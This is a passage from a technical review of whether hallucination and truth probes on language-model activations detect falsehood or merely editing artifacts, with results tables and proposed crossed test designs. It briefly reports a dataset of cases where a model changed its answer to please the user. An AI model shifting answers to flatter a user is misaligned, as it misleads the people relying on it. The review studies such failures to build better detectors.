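The most direct comparison comes from *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023). The paper defines hallucinations as statements that the source in the prompt doesn't support, so its probes check a response against a document rather than against the world. This is useful for a transfer test because the prompt contains the relevant facts, so a probe is less likely to fail because the model doesn't know them.

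CH-Wang and colleagues had Llama-2-13B summarize news articles, continue conversations using a supplied fact, and describe restaurants from a list of attributes. Human annotators then marked the words in its responses that the source didn't support. In one conversation, for example, the supplied fact was that three consecutive strikes in bowling are a "turkey", and the model replied that a turkey takes four. The researchers call such errors "organic".

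They call the edited errors "synthetic", and these came about differently in each task:

- **Summaries.** An existing dataset, BUMP, supplied summaries that people had altered so that the article no longer supported them.
- **Conversations.** ChatGPT changed the supplied fact, and the researchers fixed its unsuccessful attempts.
- **Restaurants.** A program removed or replaced some of the attributes at random. The researchers checked that the description no longer matched and edited further if it did.

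In the conversations and restaurant descriptions, only the source was edited, and the response stayed as a person had written it. One edited source calls Elvis Presley one of the least well-known musicians of the 20th century. A reply that calls him one of the most famous then counts as an error even though it is true, so a probe for truth in the ordinary sense would get that example wrong.

For each of the model's 80 sublayers (an attention step and a feed-forward step in each of 40 layers), the researchers trained a probe that takes a weighted average of the activations over the response. A logistic regression then combined the 80 outputs. They report F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged responses that contain an error) with recall (the share of responses with errors that the probe flags):

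F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The researchers relabeled the natural errors for a 2024 revision, and many of the scores changed. In the table, "edited → natural" means the probe was trained on edited errors and tested on natural ones. The last column shows a baseline that randomly flags natural responses at the rate that gave the best F1 on separate data.

| Task | Version | Edited → edited | Edited → natural | Natural → natural | Natural → edited | Random flags |
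|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 2023 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Summaries | 2024 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Conversations | 2023 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Conversations | 2024 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Restaurants | 2023 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Restaurants | 2024 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.71 |

In the first version, probes trained on edited errors scored 0.93 to 0.98 on errors of the same kind, but only 0.48 to 0.69 on natural ones. The revised ranges are 0.86 to 0.99 on edited errors and 0.66 to 0.83 on natural ones. The drop is smaller but still occurs in every task.

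These scores are hard to compare across tasks because F1 depends on how common errors are. A classifier that flags every response has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the share *p* of responses with errors, so its F1 is 2*p*/(1 + *p*). Half of the edited examples contain errors, so this classifier would score 0.67 on them. In the revised natural data, 28% of summaries, 70% of conversational replies and 54% of restaurant descriptions contain errors, so it would score 0.44, 0.82 and 0.70 respectively.

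Against these baselines, the score of 0.83 for conversations is barely better than flagging everything, and the 0.71 for restaurants is no better than flagging at random. The probe for summaries has the lowest score of the three, 0.66, but it clearly learned something that applies to natural errors. In the first version, where the error rates were 23%, 64% and 57%, the probes for conversations and restaurants did worse than flagging at random.

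Summaries were also an exception in the first version, because the probe trained on edited errors did slightly better on natural errors than the one trained on natural errors, with 0.48 against 0.45. It did so with less training data, since BUMP provided only 1,778 examples and the researchers had labeled 3,399 natural summaries. (For the other two tasks, they matched the sizes of the training sets.)

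The exception disappeared in the revised version, where the scores are 0.66 and 0.75. In the first version, one annotator labeled each response. In the revision, three did, and a word counted as an error if at least two marked it. The revision also used more natural summaries, 4,684 in all. The probe trained on natural errors gained 0.30 from these changes, so unreliable labels probably caused much of the original exception. BUMP's smaller size may explain some of the remaining gap.

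### Shortcut or ordinary shift

The restaurant and conversation results look at first like strong evidence of a shortcut. Probes trained on natural errors detected natural errors well, so the activations contain the information needed to detect them. The same probes scored 0.90 and 0.94 on edited errors, almost as high as probes trained on edited errors, so the two kinds of error must share a detectable signal. The probes trained on edited errors seem to have relied on a different signal, or at least on one that wasn't enough to detect natural errors.

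For restaurants, however, the edited errors may have been much larger than the natural ones. The program changed a random number of attributes, from one up to all but one, so with six attributes it would change three on average. A natural error can be a single phrase, such as a claim that the restaurant is near Raja Indian Cuisine. A probe trained on large mismatches might miss such a phrase, while one trained on small mismatches would easily detect large ones. This difference in size would produce the same pattern even if the probes had learned no substitution artifact.

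In the revised results for summaries, transfer failed in the other direction, with the probe trained on natural errors scoring an F1 of just 0.17 on edited ones. It flagged at most 19% of the summaries with errors, if those made up half the test set. This probe never trained on edited text, so learning to detect edits can't explain its failure. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that the cause may be a difference between their annotation instructions and BUMP's. The writers also differed, since people wrote the BUMP summaries and Llama wrote the natural ones.

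Transfer between tasks was even worse. A probe trained on natural errors in summaries had an F1 of only 0.06 on natural errors in restaurant descriptions, so transfer can collapse even when nobody has edited the text.

Another comparison bears on surprisal. CH-Wang and colleagues tested a baseline that uses only the average log probability of the response's tokens:

| Method, tested on natural errors (2024) | Summaries | Conversations | Restaurants |
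|---|---|---|---|
| Average log probability | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Probe trained on edited errors | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Probe trained on natural errors | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

On natural errors, the probes trained on edited data did about as well as surprisal alone. We would expect this if they had mainly learned surprisal, but similar scores don't show that the two methods flag the same responses. F1 also depends on the cutoff for flagging a response. A probe trained on data with 50% errors may have a poor cutoff for data with 28% or 70% errors, even if it ranks the responses well. AUROC would have avoided this problem.

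### Twenty-two detectors on six datasets

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (May 2026) tested 22 hallucination detectors on Llama-3.3-70B and some of them on 11 other models, using six datasets. They argue that much of the field's apparent progress comes from how researchers build the datasets. Four of the six come with correct and incorrect answers already written, which the experimenter puts into the model's input. A detector can then succeed by relying on differences in wording between the correct and incorrect answers.

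To measure this, they use a baseline with no access to the model. It represents each answer by its words, gives more weight to words that are rare in other answers, and computes the cosine similarity between the incorrect answer and the correct one:

*s* = cos(tfidf(incorrect answer), tfidf(correct answer))

The table compares its AUROC with those of two of their probes. DRIFT is a logistic regression trained on labeled examples, and its inputs are the changes in activations between layers. Approach A is trained on edited text.

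| Dataset | Answers | Wording baseline | Approach A | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Ready-made | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| MedHallu | Ready-made | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| TruthfulQA | Ready-made | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Legal | Ready-made | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| RAGTruth | Freely generated | Not given | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| HaluBench | Freely generated, according to Hussain and Kantarcioglu | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.91 |

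It's unclear how the baseline reaches an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval. The formula gives one similarity for each pair of answers, but AUROC needs a score for each answer. If both answers in a pair received the same similarity, the correct and incorrect answers would have identical sets of scores, and the AUROC would be 0.5. The paper gives no other rule for scoring individual answers. Comparing each answer with the correct one would produce two scores, but a real detector doesn't have the correct answer. The 0.98 is therefore weak evidence that wording alone reveals which answer is wrong.

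A rerun of DRIFT gives better support for the paper's argument. DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 on HaluEval's ready-made answers to 0.62 when Llama answered the questions itself. The drop is consistent with DRIFT relying on the ready-made answers, although a model's own mistakes may also be harder to detect for other reasons.

The two datasets of freely generated text give very different results. RAGTruth contains responses that models wrote from retrieved documents, in which experts marked the errors. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but their results table has two exceptions, 0.39 and 0.78. The 0.78 is for a method that measures how much the activations vary when the model answers the same prompt ten times.

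The researchers set aside a fifth of each dataset for testing, so this sample of 500 responses leaves only 100 test items. With that few, a probe with no skill would score between about 0.38 and 0.62 in 95% of cases, so the results can't distinguish a useless probe from a slightly useful one.

On HaluBench, DRIFT and a version of Azaria and Mitchell's probe both scored about 0.91 with Llama-3.3-70B and averaged 0.88 across the twelve models. The wording baseline scored 0.77, so some of the probes' success could still come from wording. Hussain and Kantarcioglu count the probes' results as genuine detection because they put the baseline at chance on freely generated text, but the 0.77 in their own table is above chance, and the table gives no baseline value for RAGTruth. The probes were also trained on HaluBench, so the 0.91 is not a transfer result.

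In the paper's transfer tests, DRIFT had an AUROC of 0.73 on HaluBench after training on HaluEval's ready-made answers, and 0.80 after training on HaluBench itself. The HaluEval probe did no better than chance on RAGTruth, at 0.51. A probe trained on RAGTruth scored 0.31 on HaluBench, well below chance.

Approach A comes closest to a probe trained on swapped passages. A program corrupts a response by swapping an entity, changing a number, flipping a negation or making what the paper calls a "boundary violation". A small neural network then trains on the difference between the original response's activations and the corrupted copy's. The training uses no truth labels, so the network is an edit detector by design.

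In the main results, Approach A was close to chance on five datasets and reached an AUROC of 0.68 on HaluBench. This is roughly what we would expect from an edit detector on errors that weren't made by the program that edited its training text. But other tables in the paper don't match these results. One lists 0.97 for Approach A on HaluEval instead of 0.54, and another lists 0.71 on TruthfulQA instead of 0.54. The latter table also lists 0.67 on TruthfulQA and 0.54 on RAGTruth for training on entity swaps alone.

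If the higher TruthfulQA figures are right, a probe can learn something from swaps that helps it detect other errors. The paper also doesn't explain how Approach A scores a single response, since its input is the difference between two sets of activations. Until someone resolves these points, the paper's results are only weak evidence either way.

### Probes that do transfer

Some probes do transfer to new material, including one trained on errors that an AI model was told to write. In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) had an "observer" model read an article followed by a summary, and trained a linear probe on the observer's activations at the final period. A GPT-4.1 model made the incorrect examples by replacing one sentence of a summary with a sentence containing an invented detail, and the correct examples by replacing a sentence with a new one that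 the article supported. Because both classes were edited, the probe couldn't separate them just by detecting a replacement.

The probe had F1 scores of 0.99 and 0.97 on two sets of news articles, and lost little when the researchers trained it on one set and tested it on the other. A baseline that measures word overlap with the article fell from 0.78 to 0.42 when tested across sets. However, GPT-4.1 followed the same instructions for both sets, so any patterns in the details it invented would carry over. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and call for tests on natural errors.

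Their other results suggest that such a shared cue might involve repetition. When they ran the probe on a million excerpts of unrelated text, the excerpts it rated as least like hallucinations were full of repetition. They also added the probe's direction to the activations of Gemma-2-2B as it wrote summaries. Pushing strongly toward hallucination produced hallucinations in 86% of summaries and repetition in fewer than 5%. Pushing equally hard the other way produced hallucinations in 35% and repetition in 84%.

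The direction thus affects what the model writes, but it may separate new material from repeated material. A supported sentence in a summary restates the article and an invented one adds something, so a probe for novelty would do well on this task. The researchers also tested short stories whose endings contradict an earlier fact, such as a bald character going for a haircut. Detecting novelty should help less with these stories. The probe's F1 with Gemma-2-9B was 0.75, which was lower than on the summaries but higher than the 0.66 for word overlap.

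Probes trained on natural errors have transferred further. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, asked models for long answers full of names, dates and citations. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web and labeled each of these entities as supported or not. The researchers trained probes on about 25,000 labeled answers, including some short answers to trivia questions. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B:

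| Test set | Linear probe | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers, as in training | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Medical answers, not in training | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Mathematics solutions, not in training | 0.86 | 0.78 |

This probe was trained on unedited text, so it can't have learned substitution artifacts. It also clearly outperformed perplexity, which suggests that it isn't just measuring surprisal. Its success on medicine and mathematics shows that a probe can work on new topics, so a change of topic is a less convincing explanation when a probe trained on edited text fails. However, few such probes have had as much training data.

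The format mattered even with natural errors. Probes trained only on trivia answers had AUROCs about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers. In the other direction, the gap was less than 0.05.

Natural errors can also have misleading cues. Obeso and colleagues counted an entity as hallucinated if the web search found too little information about it, so obscure but real names may be overrepresented among the errors. A human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. They also found that probes attached to one model could detect errors in another model's text, usually with AUROCs only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. They take this as a sign that the probes capture factuality in general, but the same result would occur if the probes relied on something visible in the text, such as the rarity of a name.

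Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to remove such cues through the way they labeled the examples. They collected three small models' answers to trivia questions, so the errors were again natural. After each answer they added the word "True" or "False", and they trained a probe to predict whether the added word was right. Half of the correct answers got "True" and half got "False", and the wrong answers were split the same way, so an answer's length or style can't predict the label by itself.

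Without further training, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.74 on the models' answers to HaluEval questions and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA. They beat ordinary probes, which were trained to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, in five of six comparisons, even though the ordinary probes did better on the original trivia questions for two of the three models. This is consistent with the ordinary probes having relied on cues specific to their training set. But the two kinds of probe also used different tokens, so their labels may not explain the whole difference in performance.

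The design doesn't remove answer cues as completely as Bhandari and colleagues claim. Suppose correct answers tend to be short. "True" will then usually be correct when it follows a short answer and incorrect when it follows a long one, so length and the added word together predict the label. A linear probe can't use this combination unless the activations already contain it, but a nonlinear probe can, and their best probes were mostly nonlinear. The method also wouldn't help with standard swapped pairs. "True" would be correct whenever it followed an unedited passage and incorrect whenever it followed an edited one, so the probe could still learn to detect edits.

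*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) used wrong options from existing question sets as its errors, so they were neither natural nor edited. The paper computed a mass-mean direction from the correct and incorrect options for fifty questions in a general science test. On other factual subjects, this direction picked the right option 6 to 20 percentage points more often than a method based on the model's probabilities. It failed on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions.

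A direction computed from fifty TruthfulQA questions was 72% to 81% accurate on that set. In two of the three models compared, the directions for different kinds of question were nearly at right angles to each other. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that models represent several kinds of correctness separately. If so, a probe trained on swapped names and dates could fail on other kinds of error even if it had learned to detect false names and dates rather than signs of editing.

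## Tests that separate the effect of editing from the effect of falsehood

When a probe trained on swapped passages does badly on natural errors, the text has usually changed in topic, writer and length too. A sharper test holds these fixed and varies only whether someone edited the passage and whether it is true. Jayabahu recommends scoring one frozen direction across all conditions and reporting its scores beside those of retrained probes. Retrained probes show only what information the activations contain, so the frozen direction is needed to show what the original probe relied on.

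### The crossed test set

Suppose a probe reports the probability that a passage is false, so that a high score here means "false", and gives these invented averages to the four kinds of passage in a crossed test set:

| Passage | Who guards the gates | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited and true | Saint Peter, as in the original | 0.1 |
| Edited and false | Mary Quant, after a swap | 0.9 |
| Edited and true | Simon Peter, after an alias swap | 0.7 |
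| Unedited and false | Saint Paul, because the writer confused the apostles | 0.3 |

To find the effect of editing, we compare edited and unedited passages that are equally true, and average the two differences. For falsehood, we compare true and false passages that are equally edited:

edit effect = ½ [(0.7 − 0.1) + (0.9 − 0.3)] = 0.6

falsehood effect = ½ [(0.3 − 0.1) + (0.9 − 0.7)] = 0.2

Three-quarters of this probe's total difference of 0.8 comes from editing, but standard pairs would show only the total, and the probe would look excellent. The probe even rates the edited true passages as more likely to be false (0.7) than the passages with real mistakes (0.3). That comparison is the most informative in the set, because a truth probe and an edit detector rank the two groups in opposite orders.

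In this example, falsehood adds 0.2 whether or not anyone edited the passage. Suppose instead that the edited true passages average 0.3 and the unedited false ones 0.2. Falsehood then adds only 0.1 to unedited passages but 0.6 to edited ones, a difference statisticians call an interaction. It would mean that the probe responds mainly to names that are both inserted and false, perhaps because only those clash with the rest of the text. The average falsehood effect of 0.35 would overstate the effect for natural errors, which is 0.1.

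An interaction can also come from the formula that converts the probe's total into a probability. Suppose the total starts at −4, and editing and falsehood each add 2. The probability is then 0.02 for true, unedited passages, 0.12 for passages that are only edited or only false, and 0.50 for passages that are both. Falsehood raises the probability by 0.10 in unedited passages and 0.38 in edited ones, although it adds 2 to the total in both cases. Experimenters should therefore calculate the effects from the totals.

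### Edits that leave a passage true

A probe can detect an edit only through the traces it leaves in the text. If a program replaces Saint Peter with Mary Quant and then changes the name back, the result is identical to the original, so a probe can't distinguish the two. An edited true passage is therefore a good control only if it carries the same traces as a swapped one.

Alias swaps leave some of the artifacts that other entity swaps do. Human graders found alias swaps about as ungrammatical as corpus swaps, and the alias is often a rarer name than the original. Longpre and colleagues tested T5 on questions it had answered correctly from the original passage, and found that after an alias swap it gave neither form of the name at least 15% of the time. In 40% of a sample of these cases, though, the answer was another form of the right name that the strict scoring had missed.

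An alias may be much less surprising than a false name. Suppose "Simon Peter" has a surprisal 3 nats higher than "Saint Peter", and "Mary Quant" has one 14 nats higher than "Saint Peter". A probe that tracks only surprisal, and adds 0.05 to its score for each nat, might score the original passage 0.10, the alias passage 0.25 and the false passage 0.80. The experimenter would then calculate an edit effect of 0.15 and a falsehood effect of 0.55, even though the probe ignores truth. Choosing aliases and false names with similar surprisals helps, for example by comparing a rare alias such as "Petrus" with a plausible wrong answer such as "Saint Paul".

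Even with matched surprisals, only the false name clashes with the description of the keeper of the keys, so any response to that clash counts toward the falsehood effect.

Another way to make an edited true passage is to start from a real mistake and correct it. The same program can then produce two matched pairs, one by making a true passage false and the other by making a false passage true. A truth probe's score should move toward "false" after the first edit and toward "true" after the second. A detector of doubled articles or leftover pieces of names should move toward "false" both times, provided that the corrections cause as much damage as the swaps.

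However, a correction usually makes the passage more probable and more coherent, so the score of a probe that responds to surprisal or to clashes would move toward "true", just as a truth probe's would. Alias swaps and corrections therefore expose different artifacts, and experimenters should report their results separately instead of pooling them as "edited true".

### The closest experiment so far

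No published study appears to have run all four combinations on a truth probe with entity-swapped passages. *ChainCheck* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It tested whether models can recognize that a set of passages contains enough evidence to answer a question. Each question requires combining two passages. For example, finding where a film's director was born might require one passage that identifies the director as Anna Berg and another that gives Anna Berg's birthplace as Norway.

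Han and colleagues compared three versions of each set:

- **Original.** Nobody has edited the passages, and the chain is intact.
- **Consistent swap.** A program replaces Anna Berg with another name in both passages, so the chain is still intact.
- **Broken chain.** The program replaces the name only in the later passage, so nothing connects it to the film.

They did not build the fourth version, a broken chain without an edit, because they saw no way to break a chain without editing the text. Researchers who study truth can find unedited errors more easily, because people and language models make plenty of mistakes on their own.

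The main experiment used probes trained on activations from Qwen3.8-27B to separate original sets from broken ones. The simplest probe, a logistic regression on a single layer, ranked the original above the broken version with a within-pair AUROC of 0.97. Han and colleagues measured the edit effect as the AUROC for the original against the consistent swap, minus 0.5. They measured the chain effect the same way, comparing the consistent swap with the broken chain. Zero means no effect, and 0.5 is the maximum.

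On 324 sets from MuSiQue, a collection of multi-step questions, every trained system had an edit effect between 0.31 and 0.44. The single-layer probe's chain effect was −0.025, with a 95% interval from −0.080 to 0.031, so it showed no sign of detecting broken chains even though it looked nearly perfect on the standard comparison. When the researchers asked Qwen directly whether the evidence was sufficient, it scored lower on the standard comparison, at 0.89, but its chain effect was 0.21 larger than its edit effect.

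Part of the probe's poor result came from the design. The consistent swap changes two passages and the broken chain only one, so a probe that responds to the number of edits would rate the consistent version as worse. In a follow-up on other MuSiQue questions, Han and colleagues edited both passages in the broken version too, and the single-layer probe's chain effect changed from negative to positive. Similarly, an alias control for a truth probe is fair only if the alias and the false name replace the same number of mentions.

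The results also varied by dataset. Without retraining, the MuSiQue systems had large edit effects on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but most also had chain effects between 0.30 and 0.47. On HotpotQA, five of the six trained systems responded more to editing than to broken chains. Asking Qwen directly no longer showed a clear advantage there, since the interval for the difference between its two effects ran from −0.007 to 0.042. A probe that passes these tests on one dataset may therefore still respond to editing on another.

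Shared documents make these results less certain. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, 76% of the 436 records belonged to a single group connected by common documents, so the data contained far fewer than 436 independent cases. Swapped passages also often share a source article or a name. To estimate the uncertainty of an edit effect, an experimenter should resample whole groups of related passages instead of single ones.

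### Facts the model cannot know

A probe of what a model takes to be true shouldn't be able to separate two versions of a claim that the model has no information about. If one version of a passage says an invented chemist was born in Lyon and the other says Nantes, the probe's AUROC should be about 0.5. If the swap also repeats an article or puts a month where a city should be, a probe that detects grammatical errors or entities of the wrong type will still separate the versions. If the probe consistently scores a famous city higher than an obscure one, it is probably responding to how common the names are.

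Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, describe how to invent suitable names. Their program splits real city names into overlapping groups of three letters and counts which group follows which. The probability of moving from group *i* to group *j* is

*P*(*j* | *i*) = count(*i* → *j*) / Σₓ count(*i* → *x*)

If "mar" is followed by another sequence 10 times in the real names, and 4 of those times the sequence is "art", the program continues from "mar" to "art" with a probability of 0.4. It generated 500 city names this way. A check against a geographical database left 310, and a web search for each of those left 219. The program then randomly assigned the cities to invented countries, which produced statements such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate."

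Invented names that look real are still unfamiliar to a model. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, compared invented statements with real ones and with statements from fiction, such as one that places Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean. The invented names had roughly the same mix of letter pairs as the real or fictional names they imitated. Even so, the invented statements were the least familiar on average across 21 models, judging by the probabilities the models assigned. Both versions of a test passage should therefore use invented names, or neither should. Statements from fiction don't suit this test, because a model may well have learned them.

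The score for a single invented statement also means little. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested ordinary true-or-false probes on 16 models and added a procedure that let the probes abstain, but the probes still often confidently classified invented statements as true or false. The test should therefore compare the scores of the two versions instead of checking whether either score is near 0.5.

Han and colleagues ran a similar control in which the swaps used made-up names. Qwen's own answers showed no edit effect (0.000, with an interval from −0.067 to 0.067), but the trained systems still showed one, so their response to edits didn't depend on any information about the inserted person.

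Events from after a model's training offer more natural material, as Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest. An experimenter could take a news report about a recent tournament and run the usual program to swap the winner. The prose and the names are real, and only the result is missing from the model's training data. But the model might assign a higher probability to the favorite winning, and a probe that tracks this probability would then beat chance without detecting any artifact. The report might also describe the winner's home stadium, which would not match the new name. To avoid both problems, experimenters should choose outcomes that were hard to predict and remove details that identify the winner.

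The opposite result, where a probe's accuracy falls to chance on facts the model couldn't have learned, is harder to interpret. Such a probe doesn't rely on broken grammar or mismatched types, but it may still rely on conflicts between the text and facts the model did learn.

### Baselines for comparison

A baseline measures how well a classifier can separate the passages without the information the truth probe is supposed to use. A text-only classifier doesn't use the model's activations. The simplest kind counts words and short phrases, and detects when the program inserts some names much more often than others. A surprisal baseline uses only a few numbers, such as the surprisal of the name, the highest surprisal in the passage and the average surprisal over all tokens.

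A weak baseline can make edited passages seem free of artifacts. Han and colleagues' surface classifier, which used word overlap, length and similar features, reached only 0.57 on the MuSiQue swaps, below their preset limit of 0.65. On HotpotQA, they scored each passage separately by its log probability under a language model, so the model never read the chain. This score ranked the original above the broken version with an AUROC of 0.997. The two figures come from different datasets, but they show that a surface classifier can miss what a measure of surprisal might catch.

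A powerful language model used as the text-only classifier could identify the false passages from facts it has already learned, without relying on editing artifacts. Success with a stronger classifier is therefore weaker evidence that the passages contain artifacts.

Another baseline applies the same probing method to a model that lacks the facts. The experimenter checks with a closed-book test that this model can't answer the questions, then trains a new probe on its activations and tests it on the same passages. If the new probe works nearly as well as the original, the passages must be separable without knowledge of the answers. If it fails, the missing facts may be the reason, or the model may just be worse at detecting improbable names and clashes. At the extreme, a model with random weights has learned no facts, grammar or probabilities, so a probe trained on it can detect only cues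 that come directly from the words.

All these comparisons should use the same training and test passages, and the experimenter should look at individual pairs as well as overall scores. If surprisal ranks 20% of the pairs in the wrong order, the experimenter should check how the probe does on those pairs, because a probe that only tracks surprisal would get most of them wrong. On Han and colleagues' HotpotQA sets, the log-probability baseline was wrong on only about 7 of 2,214 pairs (ignoring ties). That is too few to show that a probe does more than track surprisal, however well it scores.

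Even a probe that beats every baseline may not be detecting falsehood. Suppose that surprisal alone gives an AUROC of 0.80, clashes with the rest of the passage give 0.75, and wording gives 0.65. If these cues are independent and normally distributed, a probe that combines them optimally will reach 0.87 without any information about truth. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's wording baseline, for example, could expose only one of these cues.

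Von Klinski and colleagues encountered this problem in lie detectors. They built tests for likelihood, for obedience to a formatting instruction, and for the beliefs of a character the model is asked to play. In one prompt in the third test, the character privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13, but nothing tells the model to say so. Each of the eight existing probes they examined failed at least one of the three tests.

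### Control tasks with random labels

Researchers often check probes with a control task, in which a probe of the same kind learns labels that someone has assigned at random. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the method for probes that identify parts of speech. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The tags had nothing to do with grammar, so a probe could learn them only by memorizing which word had which tag. They then defined selectivity:

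selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On activations from ELMo, an early language model, two kinds of probe did equally well on the real task but very differently on the control:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network's high score on parts of speech is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo represents grammar, because the network could have memorized much of the vocabulary.

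A similar control for swapped passages would give each name a random label and test the probe on new passages with the same names. This would show how easily the probe can memorize that "Mary Quant" means "false". But it wouldn't distinguish a truth probe from an edit detector, because random labels have no connection to truth or editing. A probe that is 90% accurate on the real labels and 50% accurate on the random ones has a selectivity of 40 points, whether it detects falsehood or doubled articles.

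High selectivity doesn't show that the activations encode the target property when another property always has the same label, though *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes it as a sign that they do. Selectivity has also been criticized as a measure of memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the activations came from a model with random weights, so that accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe.

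Experimenters can test for a known confound by building a control around it. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which of a model's internal states would lead to success. Success was more common at some positions in the text than at others, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but broke any other link between states and labels. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for one model and 0.26 for the other.

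The equivalent control for swapped passages shuffles the labels "true" and "false" among the edited passages and, separately, among the unedited ones. With standard pairs, this changes nothing, because every edited passage is labeled "false" and every unedited one "true". The control probe is the same as the real one, so selectivity is exactly zero. The control is useful only when both groups contain true and false passages, so it also needs a crossed set.

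### Changing how statements become false

Swapping a name is only one way to make a statement false. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, had Gemini-3-Pro write true statements and then falsify them in several ways:

| Operation | True statement | False statement |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Peter Pan can fly. | Peter Pan cannot fly. |
| Altered quantity | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes. | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes. |
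| Substitution | Paris is the capital of France. | Berlin is the capital of France. |

An experimenter can train a probe on one kind of edit and test it on another. A probe that relies on misplaced names should fail when the false version differs only in a number or a "not". Changing a number is the weaker test, because a wrong number is often improbable too, so a probe that tracks surprisal could still succeed. Negation separates truth from surprisal better, as in Marks and Tegmark's control. The test also needs true negated statements, such as "Berlin is not the capital of France". Without them, the probe could identify the false statements by the word "not" alone.

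Ying and colleagues report how well probes transfer between subjects, but they don't report transfer between operations. On Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on facts about the world. Probes also transferred well among logic, fiction and ethics. The definitions, facts, logic and fiction all went through the same mix of operations, and in each the false statements were the ones that Gemini had rewritten. A probe that partly detected traces of the rewriting could therefore also have transferred well. Ying and colleagues hoped that the variety would reduce the risk of spurious cues. It does make it harder for a single cue to explain everything, but it doesn't separate falsehood from rewriting.

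The same probes scored only about 0.55 on cases where the model had changed its answer to please the user. Nobody had edited these answers, so an edit detector would fail on them. But chat training may explain at least part of the result. In the same test, the AUROC was 0.74 for the version of Llama-70B from before chat training and 0.62 for the chat version. Editing can't account for that difference, because the probes for both versions were trained on the same kinds of statements. A probe trained on all the datasets together, including the answers changed to please the user, did well on all of them.

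Success on new datasets is open to similar doubts. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) used truth probes that generalized well to other datasets, but its limitations section allows that they may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. To rule these out, an experimenter would have to combine a change of operation with the other tests:

| Test | Result expected from a truth probe | Result expected from an edit detector | What stays ambiguous |
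|---|---|---|---|
| Edited true against unedited false | Rates the false passages as more false | Rates the true passages as more false | Natural errors may also be improbable or clash with the text |
| Alias swap | Score hardly changes | Score moves toward "false" | An alias may be less surprising than a false name, and it causes no clash |
| Correction of a real error | Score moves toward "true" | Score moves toward "false" if the edit damages the text | A detector of surprisal or clashes also moves toward "true" |
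| Swap in an unknowable fact | AUROC near 0.5 | AUROC above 0.5 if the swap leaves traces | The model may guess the answer, and a detector of clashes with known facts may also fall to chance |
| Text-only and surprisal baselines | Works on pairs that the baselines get wrong | Fails on many of the same pairs | The probe may combine several artifacts |
| New probe on a model without the facts | New probe near chance | New probe nearly as accurate | The other model may also be worse at detecting artifacts |
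| Control task with random labels | Low accuracy on the random labels | Low accuracy on the random labels | The test can't separate the two |
| Different falsifying operation | Still works | Fails unless the operations leave similar traces | Models may represent different kinds of falsehood separately |

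## Building conflict passages that do not give the edit away

Experimenters can reduce the problem by building false passages that differ from true ones in little besides their truth. This takes several steps, because a fix that removes one artifact usually leaves others and may add a new one.

Here is a short true passage: "Canberra is the capital of Australia. The city lies inland, on Lake Burley Griffin, and has fewer than a million residents." The table shows how its false version changes as the method improves.

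| Method | False version |
|---|---|
| Substitute of the same broad type | Taiwan is the capital of Australia. The city lies inland, on Lake Burley Griffin, and has fewer than a million residents. |
| Substitute from the same relation | Néma is the capital of Australia. The city lies inland, on Lake Burley Griffin, and has fewer than a million residents. |
| Substitute that is also about as probable | Sydney is the capital of Australia. The city lies inland, on Lake Burley Griffin, and has fewer than a million residents. |
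| Dependent details replaced | Sydney is the capital of Australia. The city lies on the coast, around Sydney Harbour, and has more than five million residents. |
| Both versions reworded | Australia has its capital at Sydney, a coastal city of more than five million people around Sydney Harbour. |

### Choosing the fact and the substitute

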